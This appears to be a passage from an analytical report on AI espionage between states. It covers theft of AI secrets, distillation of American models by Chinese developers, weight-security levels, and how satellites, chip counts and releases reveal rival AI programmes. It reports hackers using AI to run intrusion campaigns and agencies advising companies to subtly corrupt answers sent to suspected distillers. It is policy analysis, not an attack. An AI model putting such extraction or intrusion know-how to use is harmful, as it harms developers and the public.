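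Tacit skill probably protects AI companies less than it protects makers of jet engines. Many AI researchers move between competing firms and take their skill with them, as people did in the industries Mansfield studied. They move less freely between rival countries, and less still if governments restrict their travel. The Soviet project did well with stolen information partly because it already had excellent physicists. China also has many strong AI researchers, so East Germany's better results in industries near the frontier are a more relevant guide than its average.

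Whether a saving of one or two years matters depends on the speed of the race. History Today considers such a saving insignificant beside decades of nuclear confrontation. In AI, the best openly available models have trailed the best closed ones by less than a year on common tests. If the leading states are similarly close, a theft that saved even six months could erase most of the leader's advantage, but only while the stolen system stayed near the frontier.

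## Theft and leakage from AI developers so far

A US jury has convicted a former Google engineer of stealing AI documents while he was building a business in China. American companies and agencies accuse Chinese developers of copying abilities from American models by collecting millions of the models' answers. China's government rejects the accusation. There seems to be no public confirmation that any state has stolen the weights of a leading closed model, although such a theft could easily stay secret.

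### Documents taken from Google and OpenAI

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to a January 2026 press release from the U.S. Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential information between May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's custom AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, a network card that moves data quickly between machines, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

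While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a November 2023 Zhisuan document that mentions experience with Google's computing platform and adds, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that in August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out all seven espionage counts because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit, which the charge requires. He upheld the seven trade-secret counts.

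The timing of the evidence probably mattered, because the judge's order concerned what Ding knew or intended while he was copying the files, up to April 2023. Ding applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai months later, in late 2023, promising to help China catch up in computing infrastructure.

On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, though each remaining count carried a maximum of ten years. The sentence also included two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing. In October, the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

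The surviving conviction establishes that Ding, an employee, took valuable secrets, but not that the Chinese government sent him or that anyone in China received the files. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) quotes his lawyer telling the jury that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell them.

Google's documents explain how to build and operate the machines that train successive models, so they should stay useful for longer than stolen weights, which give a thief one model that may be out of date within a year or so. The documents might be especially valuable to a developer that has to combine many weaker chips because it can't buy the best ones. But the thief would still need a factory able to make the chips, and engineers who could adapt software written for Google's hardware. The documents also reveal little about how capable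 Google's unreleased models are.

In *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets, Raising Fears That China Could, Too* (2024), Cade Metz reported in *The New York Times* that a hacker had entered an internal OpenAI forum in early 2023 and taken details from employees' discussions of the company's technology. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Executives told the staff in April 2023, but they didn't tell the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The public learned of the breach from the *Times* more than a year later. The public record may therefore be missing thefts that companies noticed but didn't disclose, in addition to those they never noticed.

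### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation trains a new model (the student) on answers from an existing one (the teacher), so nobody has to enter a company's network to copy its model. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model against the competitor's wishes.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000, about 1% of the total, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

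The number of exchanges is a poor guide to what a developer gained from them. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes a November 2024 paper in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used those to train one of Alibaba's Qwen models further. If a few thousand well-chosen answers are worth collecting, 150,000 could be quite valuable.

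In an April White House memorandum, Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science adviser, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale distillation, according to AP (2026). A day earlier, a House committee had advanced a bill to create a public list of companies responsible for such copying and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). Press reports sometimes confused distillation with hacking. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* reports that Kratsios described foreign entities "cracking into" American networks, but other accounts of the memorandum don't mention this.

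In September, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI made the most detailed government accusation so far. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and think it likely that the Chinese government knew about it.

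Two days later, Anthropic publicly attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to operators linked to Alibaba, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). That is over nine times the total for all three companies in February. The increase may partly reflect better detection, since Anthropic can count only the exchanges it notices.

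### China's reply and the strength of the evidence

China's Ministry of Commerce answered the three agencies on 9 September. The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026) includes a translation. The ministry called the accusation baseless. It said distillation is a neutral technique used by companies everywhere, including American companies that distil Chinese models. It also accused Washington of double standards and of trying to monopolise computing power, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies.

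Most of this reply is about whether distillation is acceptable. The ministry doesn't deny, company by company, that the six collected the answers. A Foreign Ministry spokeswoman also rejected the accusations but said she hadn't read the specific reports, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026).

The charge of double standards is partly fair, because American companies do distil models. But Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models, often under licences that allow distillation, as DeepSeek's licence for R1 explicitly does. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and its terms forbid customers to train competing models without permission. Distilling a model that its owner gives away is different from distilling one that its owner has refused to sell you, even if the technique is the same. The ministry's better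 argument is that the refusals are unfair, but that is more a complaint about trade than a defence against the accusation.

However, breaking a company's terms of use is not necessarily a crime. The Straits Times article on Chinese use of American models states that distillation is not illegal, and Fortune (2026) treats the boundary between theft and standard industry practice as unsettled. It is therefore disputed whether most of these cases, unlike Ding's, count as theft.

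Some of the companies have denied relying on American models. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Moonshot told Chinese media its Kimi K3 model had improved because of changes to its architecture, not through distillation. DeepSeek's researchers told the referees of their 2025 paper in *Nature* that R1 hadn't learned from reasoning examples copied from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that its underlying model had probably absorbed some AI-written text from the web. Such text can make two companies' models somewhat alike without either company intending it.

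Outsiders can't check the accusations properly because the account records are private. Anthropic says it attributed each campaign with high confidence, using technical data about the accounts and sometimes corroboration from other companies. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times complained in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the US agencies had provided no evidence. The agencies did give details, including lists of the American models that each company had allegedly used, but these details are themselves allegations.

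The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled a set of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But their list includes two models that came out after that period, GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of that September. DeepSeek kept updating V3 through 2025, so it could have used them for a later version, but then the stated period is wrong. The list for Moonshot is also odd because it includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI publishes for anyone to download. These oddities don't refute the main accusation, but they suggest that the agencies assembled the advisory without enough care.

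The accusers also have their own interests. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with cheaper Chinese models, and Anthropic has long supported restrictions on chip exports to China. It argues that distillation strengthens the case for those restrictions, because Chinese companies owe part of their progress to American models and need advanced chips to distil on a large scale. That could be true, but it makes the benefit of the controls very hard to test, because slow Chinese progress can be credited to the controls and fast progress to copying. The US government was preparing to tighten the same controls. The Chinese government and its companies have an equally obvious interest in avoiding sanctions.

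The accusations also don't count as independent confirmations, because more than one of them may rest on the same observations. Anthropic passes technical evidence to the authorities, and the White House promised in April to share intelligence with American AI companies, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*.

The best evidence from outside this group is a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, which The Straits Times published in November 2026. The documents show Chinese universities and companies openly using answers from American models as training data. One person familiar with the discussions also told the reporters that Chinese developers had asked a regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection begins. The government documents encourage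 distillation in general but don't tell companies to distil American models.

Large-scale distillation of American models in China therefore seems very likely. There is much less evidence that the Chinese government directed it, and even the US agencies allege only that the government probably knew about it.

There is hardly any public evidence of American spying on Chinese AI laboratories, but that is a weak reason to think it doesn't happen. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed in 2014 that the NSA had broken into the networks of Huawei, the Chinese technology company. US agencies don't announce their successes, and a Chinese laboratory that discovered an American spy might also prefer to say nothing. American spies have less reason to steal weights that Chinese companies publish, but they would still want to know about unreleased models and military uses. Most of the public record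 consists of what American companies and prosecutors chose to disclose, so it can't show which side spies more.

### What distillation transfers and what it misses

Distillation transfers selected skills, such as writing code or working through a problem in steps. It works because good examples are harder to produce than to learn from. A strong model may need a lot of computing power to solve a hard problem once, but a developer can then train on the solution as often as it likes.

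The student doesn't receive the teacher's weights, its training methods or the data its owner collected. It also needs to be fairly capable already. Developers build that basic ability in pretraining, when a model learns from an enormous body of text, and refine it in post-training. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Lin that efforts to block distillation mainly affect post-training for releases between flagship models. He expects limits on access to computing power to matter more for the large pretraining runs behind the flagships.

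A distilled model may also appear closer in ability to the original model than it is. Kratsios wrote that distilled products can appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, according to ASIS International. A developer that trains its model on the original's answers to benchmark-like questions will raise its benchmark scores, but the model may improve less on unfamiliar work. In that case, an intelligence agency that relied on those scores would overestimate its rival.

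US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying, "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us," as quoted in AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). The researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University similarly warned that too much distillation could leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs. Bessent's claim is roughly right about a company that only imitates one teacher model. But a company can also learn from several teachers and do its own research, and nothing about distillation stops it from overtaking them.

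Collecting a competitor's answers can also reveal the collector's plans and data to that competitor. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, so Anthropic could see which skills MiniMax wanted. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed live conversations with their own customers through Claude, which would have given an American company some Chinese users' sensitive information. A company that detects the collection can also mislead the collector. The three US agencies advise companies to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation, which would leave the student model with worse training data.

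Blocking distillation does little to hide how capable a product is. A distiller may want millions of answers, but an analyst can roughly judge a model's capability from a few thousand test questions or from scores that other customers publish. The seller can't prevent this without making the product useless, because customers see what it can do when they use it. The seller can only keep its best model off the market, and even then rivals can infer the company's minimum capability from the models it sells.

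### Model weights

People have leaked model weights, but apparently not those of a leading closed model, and not for a state. In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. In January 2024, an employee at a customer of the French company Mistral leaked an older Mistral model that the customer had received early. In both cases, the developer had already shared copies outside the company.

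The US accusations against Chinese developers concern the use of American models' answers, not the theft of their weights. Weight theft would have been the most serious charge available, so its absence is some evidence that the US government knew of no such theft that it was willing to reveal. But an agency that had discovered a theft might keep quiet to protect its source, and a careful thief would run the stolen model privately instead of selling it. The lack of known cases is therefore only weak evidence that no theft occurred, as it was with the nuclear spies of the 1940s.

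A better question is how hard such a theft would be. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report for RAND, Sella Nevo and colleagues defined five security levels by the strongest attacker that each should usually stop:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Approximate resources of the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Individual professional hackers | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
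| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Level 5 is the relevant level in a serious race between states, because a government that believed its rival was close to a decisive system would presumably make stealing it a top priority. Nevo and colleagues judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach level 5, and that doing so would require help from national security agencies.

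Developers have since published some security targets. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it tightened its protection of the weights to a standard meant to stop most criminals and other non-state attackers, which is somewhere near level 3 on RAND's scale. The standard did not cover the most sophisticated insiders and attackers backed by states. Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale directly, and in early 2025 it recommended about level 4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. That recommendation is for a future model and doesn't show how well the company protects its current ones.

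Security may have improved by late 2026, but outsiders have little evidence to judge by, because a company that described its defences in detail would help attackers. The US agencies' September advisory doesn't provide that evidence. It urges companies to immediately detect suspicious use, alter answers and share intelligence with each other, but none of these steps would protect model weights from a spy.

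For now, it seems safest to assume that a leading state could steal a given model's weights if it tried hard enough. Hendrycks and Khoja assume this, and describe security at most AI laboratories as lax. This is a general judgement about attackers and defences, and no public case has demonstrated it.

### How AI may change theft and defence

AI that is good at finding and using software flaws could make theft easier. The RAND levels depend largely on how many skilled people an attacker has and how long they can work. If AI does most of the work, ten people may manage what once took a hundred. A company that was safe from criminal groups may then become vulnerable to them, dropping a security level even though its defences haven't changed.

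Hackers already use AI in other kinds of espionage. Anthropic said in a September 2026 report that AI had carried out or coordinated most of the operations the company had disrupted over the previous eight months, often with people only overseeing it. One group, whose methods resembled those of the Russian hackers known as Midnight Blizzard, used AI at nearly every stage of its operations against Ukrainian government, military and diplomatic targets. These hackers were users of Anthropic's own models whom the company had caught, so they may not be typical of state hackers. The report did not describe them stealing from an AI developer.

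Defenders can use the same abilities to find flaws in their own systems before a thief does, rewrite weak software, and search network logs too large for people to read. An AI developer can also use its most capable model for this before outsiders have access to it. This advantage is greatest for the company in the lead, and it shrinks if a rival steals or matches that model.

A stolen model could also help with the next theft, which is one reason the first successful theft of a model with strong cyber abilities might be worth more than the gap between the two sides suggests.

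Better software protects much less against insiders like Ding, whose employer had given him access to what he took. AI could help detect employees who copy unusual amounts of material, but many employees need to read sensitive documents to do their work. Developers are also giving AI systems access to internal code and data, and each of these systems gives spies another target to subvert. On balance, AI may well favour attackers while companies are still repairing old software, and favour defenders later. Nobody has the data to say how long that shift would take, and the early period matters most in a fast race.

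### Whether a short lag is a sign of theft

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so people often treat this figure as a measure of how far China is behind the American frontier. A gap this small does not by itself show that Chinese developers kept up by copying.

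Either copying or independent work can produce a short lag between two developers. A developer that started distilling a new American model on the day of its release could plausibly have a similar product on sale a few months later. A company that independently pursued the same publicly known idea as a competitor, but started four months later or had somewhat fewer chips, may also finish about four months behind.

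Publication also helps competitors catch up quickly. In September 2024, OpenAI showed that a model trained to reason at length before answering could do much better at mathematics and code. It did not publish the method, but its competitors now knew that the approach worked. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1 with a paper describing its training method, which other developers could build on. The US agencies say that distillation helped DeepSeek make R1, while DeepSeek denies copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, and the four-month interval is consistent with either account.

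The four-month figure is an imperfect measure of who is ahead. The comparison of open and closed models on 17 benchmarks showed that the choice of test can roughly double the estimated gap. Epoch also has to start counting when a closed model is released publicly. If the developer had already used it privately for three months, the real lag would be seven months. A closed American model may also have an open American competitor, so the lag between open and closed models isn't strictly a lag between countries.

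A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disputed this, saying it was only one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The effects of making distillation harder are more informative than the length of the lag. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported in late November that Z.AI had failed to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month as planned. One person familiar with the matter blamed this partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. If that is right, Z.AI had depended on American models, and American companies have found ways to slow the leakage.

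However, this is a single anonymous account of a few weeks' delay, and AI companies miss deadlines for many reasons. In the same week, Z.AI released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, which it says performs as well as models about three to four times its size because of a new design. If outside tests confirm this, it would be an example of the independent progress that Chinese developers claim.

If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much is due to the safeguards and how much to new American restrictions on computing power. On 19 November, the United States began to require licences for overseas data centres that supply Chinese companies with large amounts of advanced computing power. The requirement could delay Z.AI's model into 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases could double to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing.

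Comparing companies might help separate the effects of distillation from those of renting computing power abroad. Paul Triolo, a consultant whom Lin interviewed, thinks Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily than other developers on data centres abroad. A developer that rents little computing power overseas, but that the Americans accuse of heavy distillation, would be a better test than either. If it kept pace after American companies blocked its access to their models, distillation was probably never its main source of progress.

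## What satellites, chip counts and public releases reveal about AI programmes

A government can photograph a rival's data centres from orbit, trace its chip purchases and test the models its companies sell, all without breaking into anything. Its estimates of what the rival's best model can do have much larger errors than its estimates of the rival's hardware.

### Data centres from above

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers build a database of AI data centres, the most detailed public work of this kind. They usually hear of a site from the news, a company announcement or social media, and sometimes find one while looking for another. They then check satellite images for cooling equipment, backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. Where local governments publish building and air-quality permits,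 the researchers read those too. States can look for the same features with their own satellites, which some arms treaties protect from interference.

Cooling matters most, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. The researchers count the cooling units, measure the fans and estimate from manufacturers' specifications how much heat each unit can remove. They use the total to work out how much power the computing equipment can draw, then divide that by the power each chip needs, including its share of the power used by the servers and network, to get the number of chips.

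Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two large fans, at one building of Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, and estimated their cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts (MW). The water flow listed in a permit implies a capacity of about 212 MW. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* put the computing equipment on the whole site at 237 MW and its cost at $9.0 billion. It put the site's computing power at the equivalent of 199,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a common unit for comparing data centres. It named Google DeepMind as the user but marked this "speculative".

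Few estimates can be checked this well. Epoch AI estimates that its figure for a site's power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. If the Omaha estimate were only that accurate, the true value could be anywhere from about 170 to 330 MW. Some errors are larger. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the researchers first mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Professional trackers also disagree. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* notes that Epoch expected Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, to be the first to reach one gigawatt, while the research firm SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth.

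Even an exact power estimate doesn't show which chips a site uses. Epoch projects that by the third quarter of 2028 Omaha's power will have grown by two thirds and its computing power more than fourfold, because newer chips do more computation per megawatt. An observer who knew the site's power but mistook the earlier mix of chips for the later one, or the reverse, would be wrong about its computing power by a factor of 2.7. Epoch usually infers the chip type from what the owner is likely to have bought by then.

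Satellite images give rivals early warning of a major expansion, because the large sites in the database take between just over one year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026). The images don't show when the owner installs the chips. Analysts can also use them to check permits and company statements, which may be out of date. But FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch hasn't published detailed instructions for reading the images, so other analysts may find its results hard to reproduce.

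The database covers an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Most of its sites are in the United States, where permits and company announcements are easy to find. Epoch is expanding its coverage abroad and published a report on a Huawei data centre in November 2026. China can probably learn more about American data centres from public records than the United States can about Chinese ones. If the United States is ahead, this favours the laggard, and in the one-sided version of the 2013 race model, the risk rises when the laggard is the one that can see its rival's capability. However, permits show only a rival's hardware, so that result may not apply to them.

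*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites can identify data centres down to roughly 10 MW, or 10,000 H100s, if nobody is trying to hide them. Smaller ones look too much like ordinary commercial buildings. The estimate comes from a single test of an image classifier, which found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed four below it. Intelligence agencies may well do better. The Omaha site is more than 20 times the 10 MW limit, so the existence of a data centre on the scale of today's largest training sites would be hard to keep secret.

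### Electricity and exhaust

A site's electricity use is another guide to its size. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW. Data centres also draw power steadily day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But Koopmanschap and Barten point out that cryptocurrency mines and some factories have equally steady demand, and US officials have identified 137 such mines in the United States. Koopmanschap and Barten also cite an estimate that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, a range so wide that one more is easy to overlook.

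Analysts need a utility's cooperation to see its records. A foreign government will seldom get access without an agreement or a successful hack, so these records are most useful to a state checking its own territory.

Exhaust can show from a distance whether a site is running. Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, studied the gas power plant that supplies Colossus 2, a SpaceXAI data centre in Memphis with a total demand of nearly one gigawatt. They used a NASA satellite instrument that measures nitrogen dioxide over the United States every hour. They lined up two weeks of readings by wind direction and averaged them, which revealed a plume too faint to see in a single image.

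They first detected the plume in December 2025, at about 530 ± 220 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour. After February 2026 it averaged 870 ± 165. Emissions rose later than the turbine count did, which suggests that the company at first ran only some of the turbines. A photograph of them could have shown the plant's capacity but not its actual output.

The method has limits for monitoring a rival. At seven power plants with monitors in their chimneys, the satellite estimates were too low by an average factor of 1.78, so Gauld and colleagues scaled up their figures for Colossus 2. Outsiders couldn't easily make this correction in a country that doesn't publish chimney measurements. Pollution per unit of electricity also varies widely between plants. Gauld and colleagues would have detected nothing if the site had emitted only about 47 kilograms an hour, the level they expected from its permit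 for permanent turbines.

An observer can learn about a programme's existence, size and activity from its electricity use and exhaust, but would need checks inside the data centre to tell whether the chips are being used to train a new model or answer customers' questions.

### Chip counts and smuggling

Chip counts can help observers look for sites that nobody has photographed. If an observer knows how many AI chips have been made and can find the owners of most of them, the number left over is a rough limit on how many anyone could be hiding. Production is fairly easy to track because it depends on so few companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, and three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need.

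Koopmanschap and Barten apply this method to Epoch's sales data, which cover 20.2 million AI chips. Epoch had traced 15.7 million of them to the company that owned them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this remainder too, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for, or about 5% of the total. If each chip matched an H100, that would in theory be enough for a cluster five times the size of Omaha. This is an upper limit, because one owner is very unlikely to have collected all the chips in one place.

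Sales records show who bought the chips, but not necessarily who uses them. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, reported in June that Chinese firms had been able to buy American chips through subsidiaries abroad. It was unclear how many they had bought, but orders to Southeast Asia, where many of the subsidiaries are, had surged over the previous year. Analysts who count these chips by location will underestimate what Chinese companies can use, but if they count by ownership instead, they may overestimate what the Chinese government could seize in a crisis.

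Smuggled chips are harder still to count. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand reached China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. If they were all H100s, 10,000 would fill a 13 MW data centre and 140,000 would need about 180 MW. The range is therefore too wide to show whether smuggling supplied one small site or a major national resource. The estimate also covers the whole country, and the chips may be spread among hundreds of firms.

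### From computing power to capability

An observer who knew a rival's hardware exactly would still need to know how the rival was using it. Suppose Google ran the whole Omaha site for 90 days on one training run, at 40% of the chips' theoretical top speed. Using Epoch's figure for the speed of an H100, the run would perform about 1.2 × 10²⁷ calculations. With only a quarter of the chips, it would perform about 3 × 10²⁶. This fourfold difference is much larger than the typical error in Epoch's estimates of a site's power, which is a factor of 1.4.

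Algorithms add another error to estimates based on hardware, because *effective* computing power is hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. A RAND report on algorithmic insights finds that for language models from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which is nearly a threefold improvement each year.

If algorithms improve threefold a year, an observer who knows a rival's hardware exactly but misses a one-year algorithmic lead will underestimate its effective computing power by a factor of three. Missing a six-month lead causes an error of a factor of 1.7. Epoch's typical hardware error equals less than four months of algorithmic progress. Hardware and algorithmic errors multiply, so an observer who underestimates the hardware by a factor of 1.4 and misses a one-year lead will underestimate effective computing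 power by a factor of 4.2. The threefold rate is uncertain, since RAND's data end in 2023 and progress may have sped up or slowed down since.

Even effective computing power does not show how capable a state's models are. Two developers with the same amount may build models of different ability because one has better data or refines its model more skilfully after the main training run. A state that has stolen the weights of a leading model may have no large training site at all, and its hardware then mostly limits how many copies it can run. American satellites helped end fears of a missile gap because officials knew roughly what one launcher could do, but nobody knows that about one data centre.

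### Released models

Testing a released model is the most direct way to measure a rival's capability from outside. Recorded Future (2025), a company that analyses security threats, inferred from public test scores that Chinese models were three to six months behind American ones. Such estimates depend heavily on the choice of test.

Developers now hold back some of their strongest models, so a release sets only a lower bound on what its maker can do. Anthropic, for instance, gave selected organisations access to its Mythos model before the public. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* sketches three ways in which China might handle a model of similar power. The developer could release it with little interference, or the government could restrict it first to ministries and then to trusted companies. In the third scenario, the model never leaves the laboratories and ministries, and outsiders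 hear only rumours of what it can do.

If China took that last course, foreign analysts would probably notice that a company had stopped releasing better models. But they would see the same thing if the company had run out of chips or ideas, so governments could interpret the lack of releases to fit their existing fears or complacency.

Even a developer's own government may not know what AI systems the developer has. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on AI systems that companies use only internally, suggests that governments could offer companies energy and better security in return for information about these systems. A state would learn more about its own side's capability from such a deal, but not about its rival's.

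Releases and hardware together can give a range for a rival's capability. Releases show the minimum, and hardware suggests a maximum if the observer's assumptions about algorithms are right. On the race models' scale from 0 to 10, a government might conclude that its rival was somewhere between 5 and 8. If the government itself were at 9, it would know that it was ahead, but at 6 it would not know whether it was ahead or behind. Remote observation therefore comes closest to public information when the gap is wide. In a close race, where the 2013 model predicts that knowledge does the most harm, neither side can tell from it who is ahead.

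### Hiring, publications and purchases

Researchers' publications and job moves may hint at methods that satellites cannot detect. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. He could draw this conclusion because they had published freely until then. Leading AI companies already say little about their methods, so a further drop in their publications would reveal less. Job advertisements and moves between companies might show that a developer is expanding its work in a particular field, but not whether that work is succeeding. No one seems to have published error rates for any of these signs.

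These signs matter more when the suspected project is small. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), AI research looks harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because its only substantial physical inputs are chips and data centres, and research needs relatively few chips. The paper suggests that intelligence agencies start with the people and organisations most likely to do restricted work, then use informants, intercepted communications and financial records of hiring or chip rentals.

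Military purchases are among the few publicly visible signs of a state's intentions. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of AI-related procurement documents that China's armed forces published over three years. The documents show the military buying advanced American chips, as well as models that developers had trained on American hardware or distilled from American models. They are good evidence that the military wants these products, but they don't cover secret purchases, and a request for a product doesn't prove that it works or that soldiers use it. The Observatory also uses the findings to argue for tighter export controls, so its reading of the documents deserves the same caution as the accusations over distillation.

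### How much could stay hidden

Published work on covert AI projects covers how much hardware a state could hide in more detail than how soon anyone would find it. The most specific figures come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China agree to slow down and let each other verify compliance.

A commenter on the group's post *Additional research for Plan A* quotes its estimate of how much AI computing power China could divert without the United States obtaining unambiguous evidence, if China began a year before the deal and both countries acted competently. The 80% confidence interval is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's total. The commenter gives the median as the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, but an earlier reply describes this as the amount before allowing for detection, so the interval and the median may not measure quite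 the same thing. According to the post, team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

The belief that most chips are easy to find supports this estimate. In their summary of an interview with the group's Daniel Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of AI computing power sits in large data centres that states could declare. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the group thinks the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, mainly because huge data centres are hard to hide and manufacturers' customer records would lead to the rest.

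That would leave much less missing than the roughly 5% in Koopmanschap and Barten's count. The gap isn't surprising, because Koopmanschap and Barten relied on public sources, whereas the AI Futures Project assumes that both governments order their companies to cooperate and admit auditors. For a race without an agreement, the 5% figure is the better guide.

The AI Futures range would mean roughly 20,000 to 280,000 hidden chips if applied to the 20.2 million chips in Epoch's data. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly conclude that outsiders can't rule out a deliberately hidden site with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think the upper end would be hard to conceal. They say that few people have studied this and that their range is very uncertain.

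People also disagree about whether a project of this size would matter. Rodriguez and Cox report the view that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. Suppose the largest declared project had 10% of the world's computing power and the hidden one had 1%. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the hidden project would need algorithms about two years ahead to match the declared one. But the commenter on the AI Futures post argues that 1.5 million H100s could be enough to build superintelligence, regardless of what anyone else has. If danger begins at a fixed level of capability, better algorithms will reduce the hardware needed to reach it, and a hidden share of computing power that is harmless today may become dangerous.

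### What a year of silence proves

Suppose an intelligence service uses four methods to check whether a rival has a hidden AI project. If the project exists, human sources have a 30% chance of finding it in a given year, intercepted communications 25%, chip accounting 20% and satellites 10%. These numbers are invented. If the methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that all four miss the project that year is 0.70 × 0.75 × 0.80 × 0.90, or about 38%. The chance that at least one finds it is therefore about 62%, about twice the chance with human sources alone.

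If analysts initially thought there was a 20% chance that the project existed, and the service never raises a false alarm, a year without a discovery lowers their estimate to about 9%. The chance that the project existed and the service missed it was 0.20 × 0.38, or 7.6%, and the chance that there was no project was 80%. The first is about 9% of the total. A second year without a discovery would lower the estimate to about 3%.

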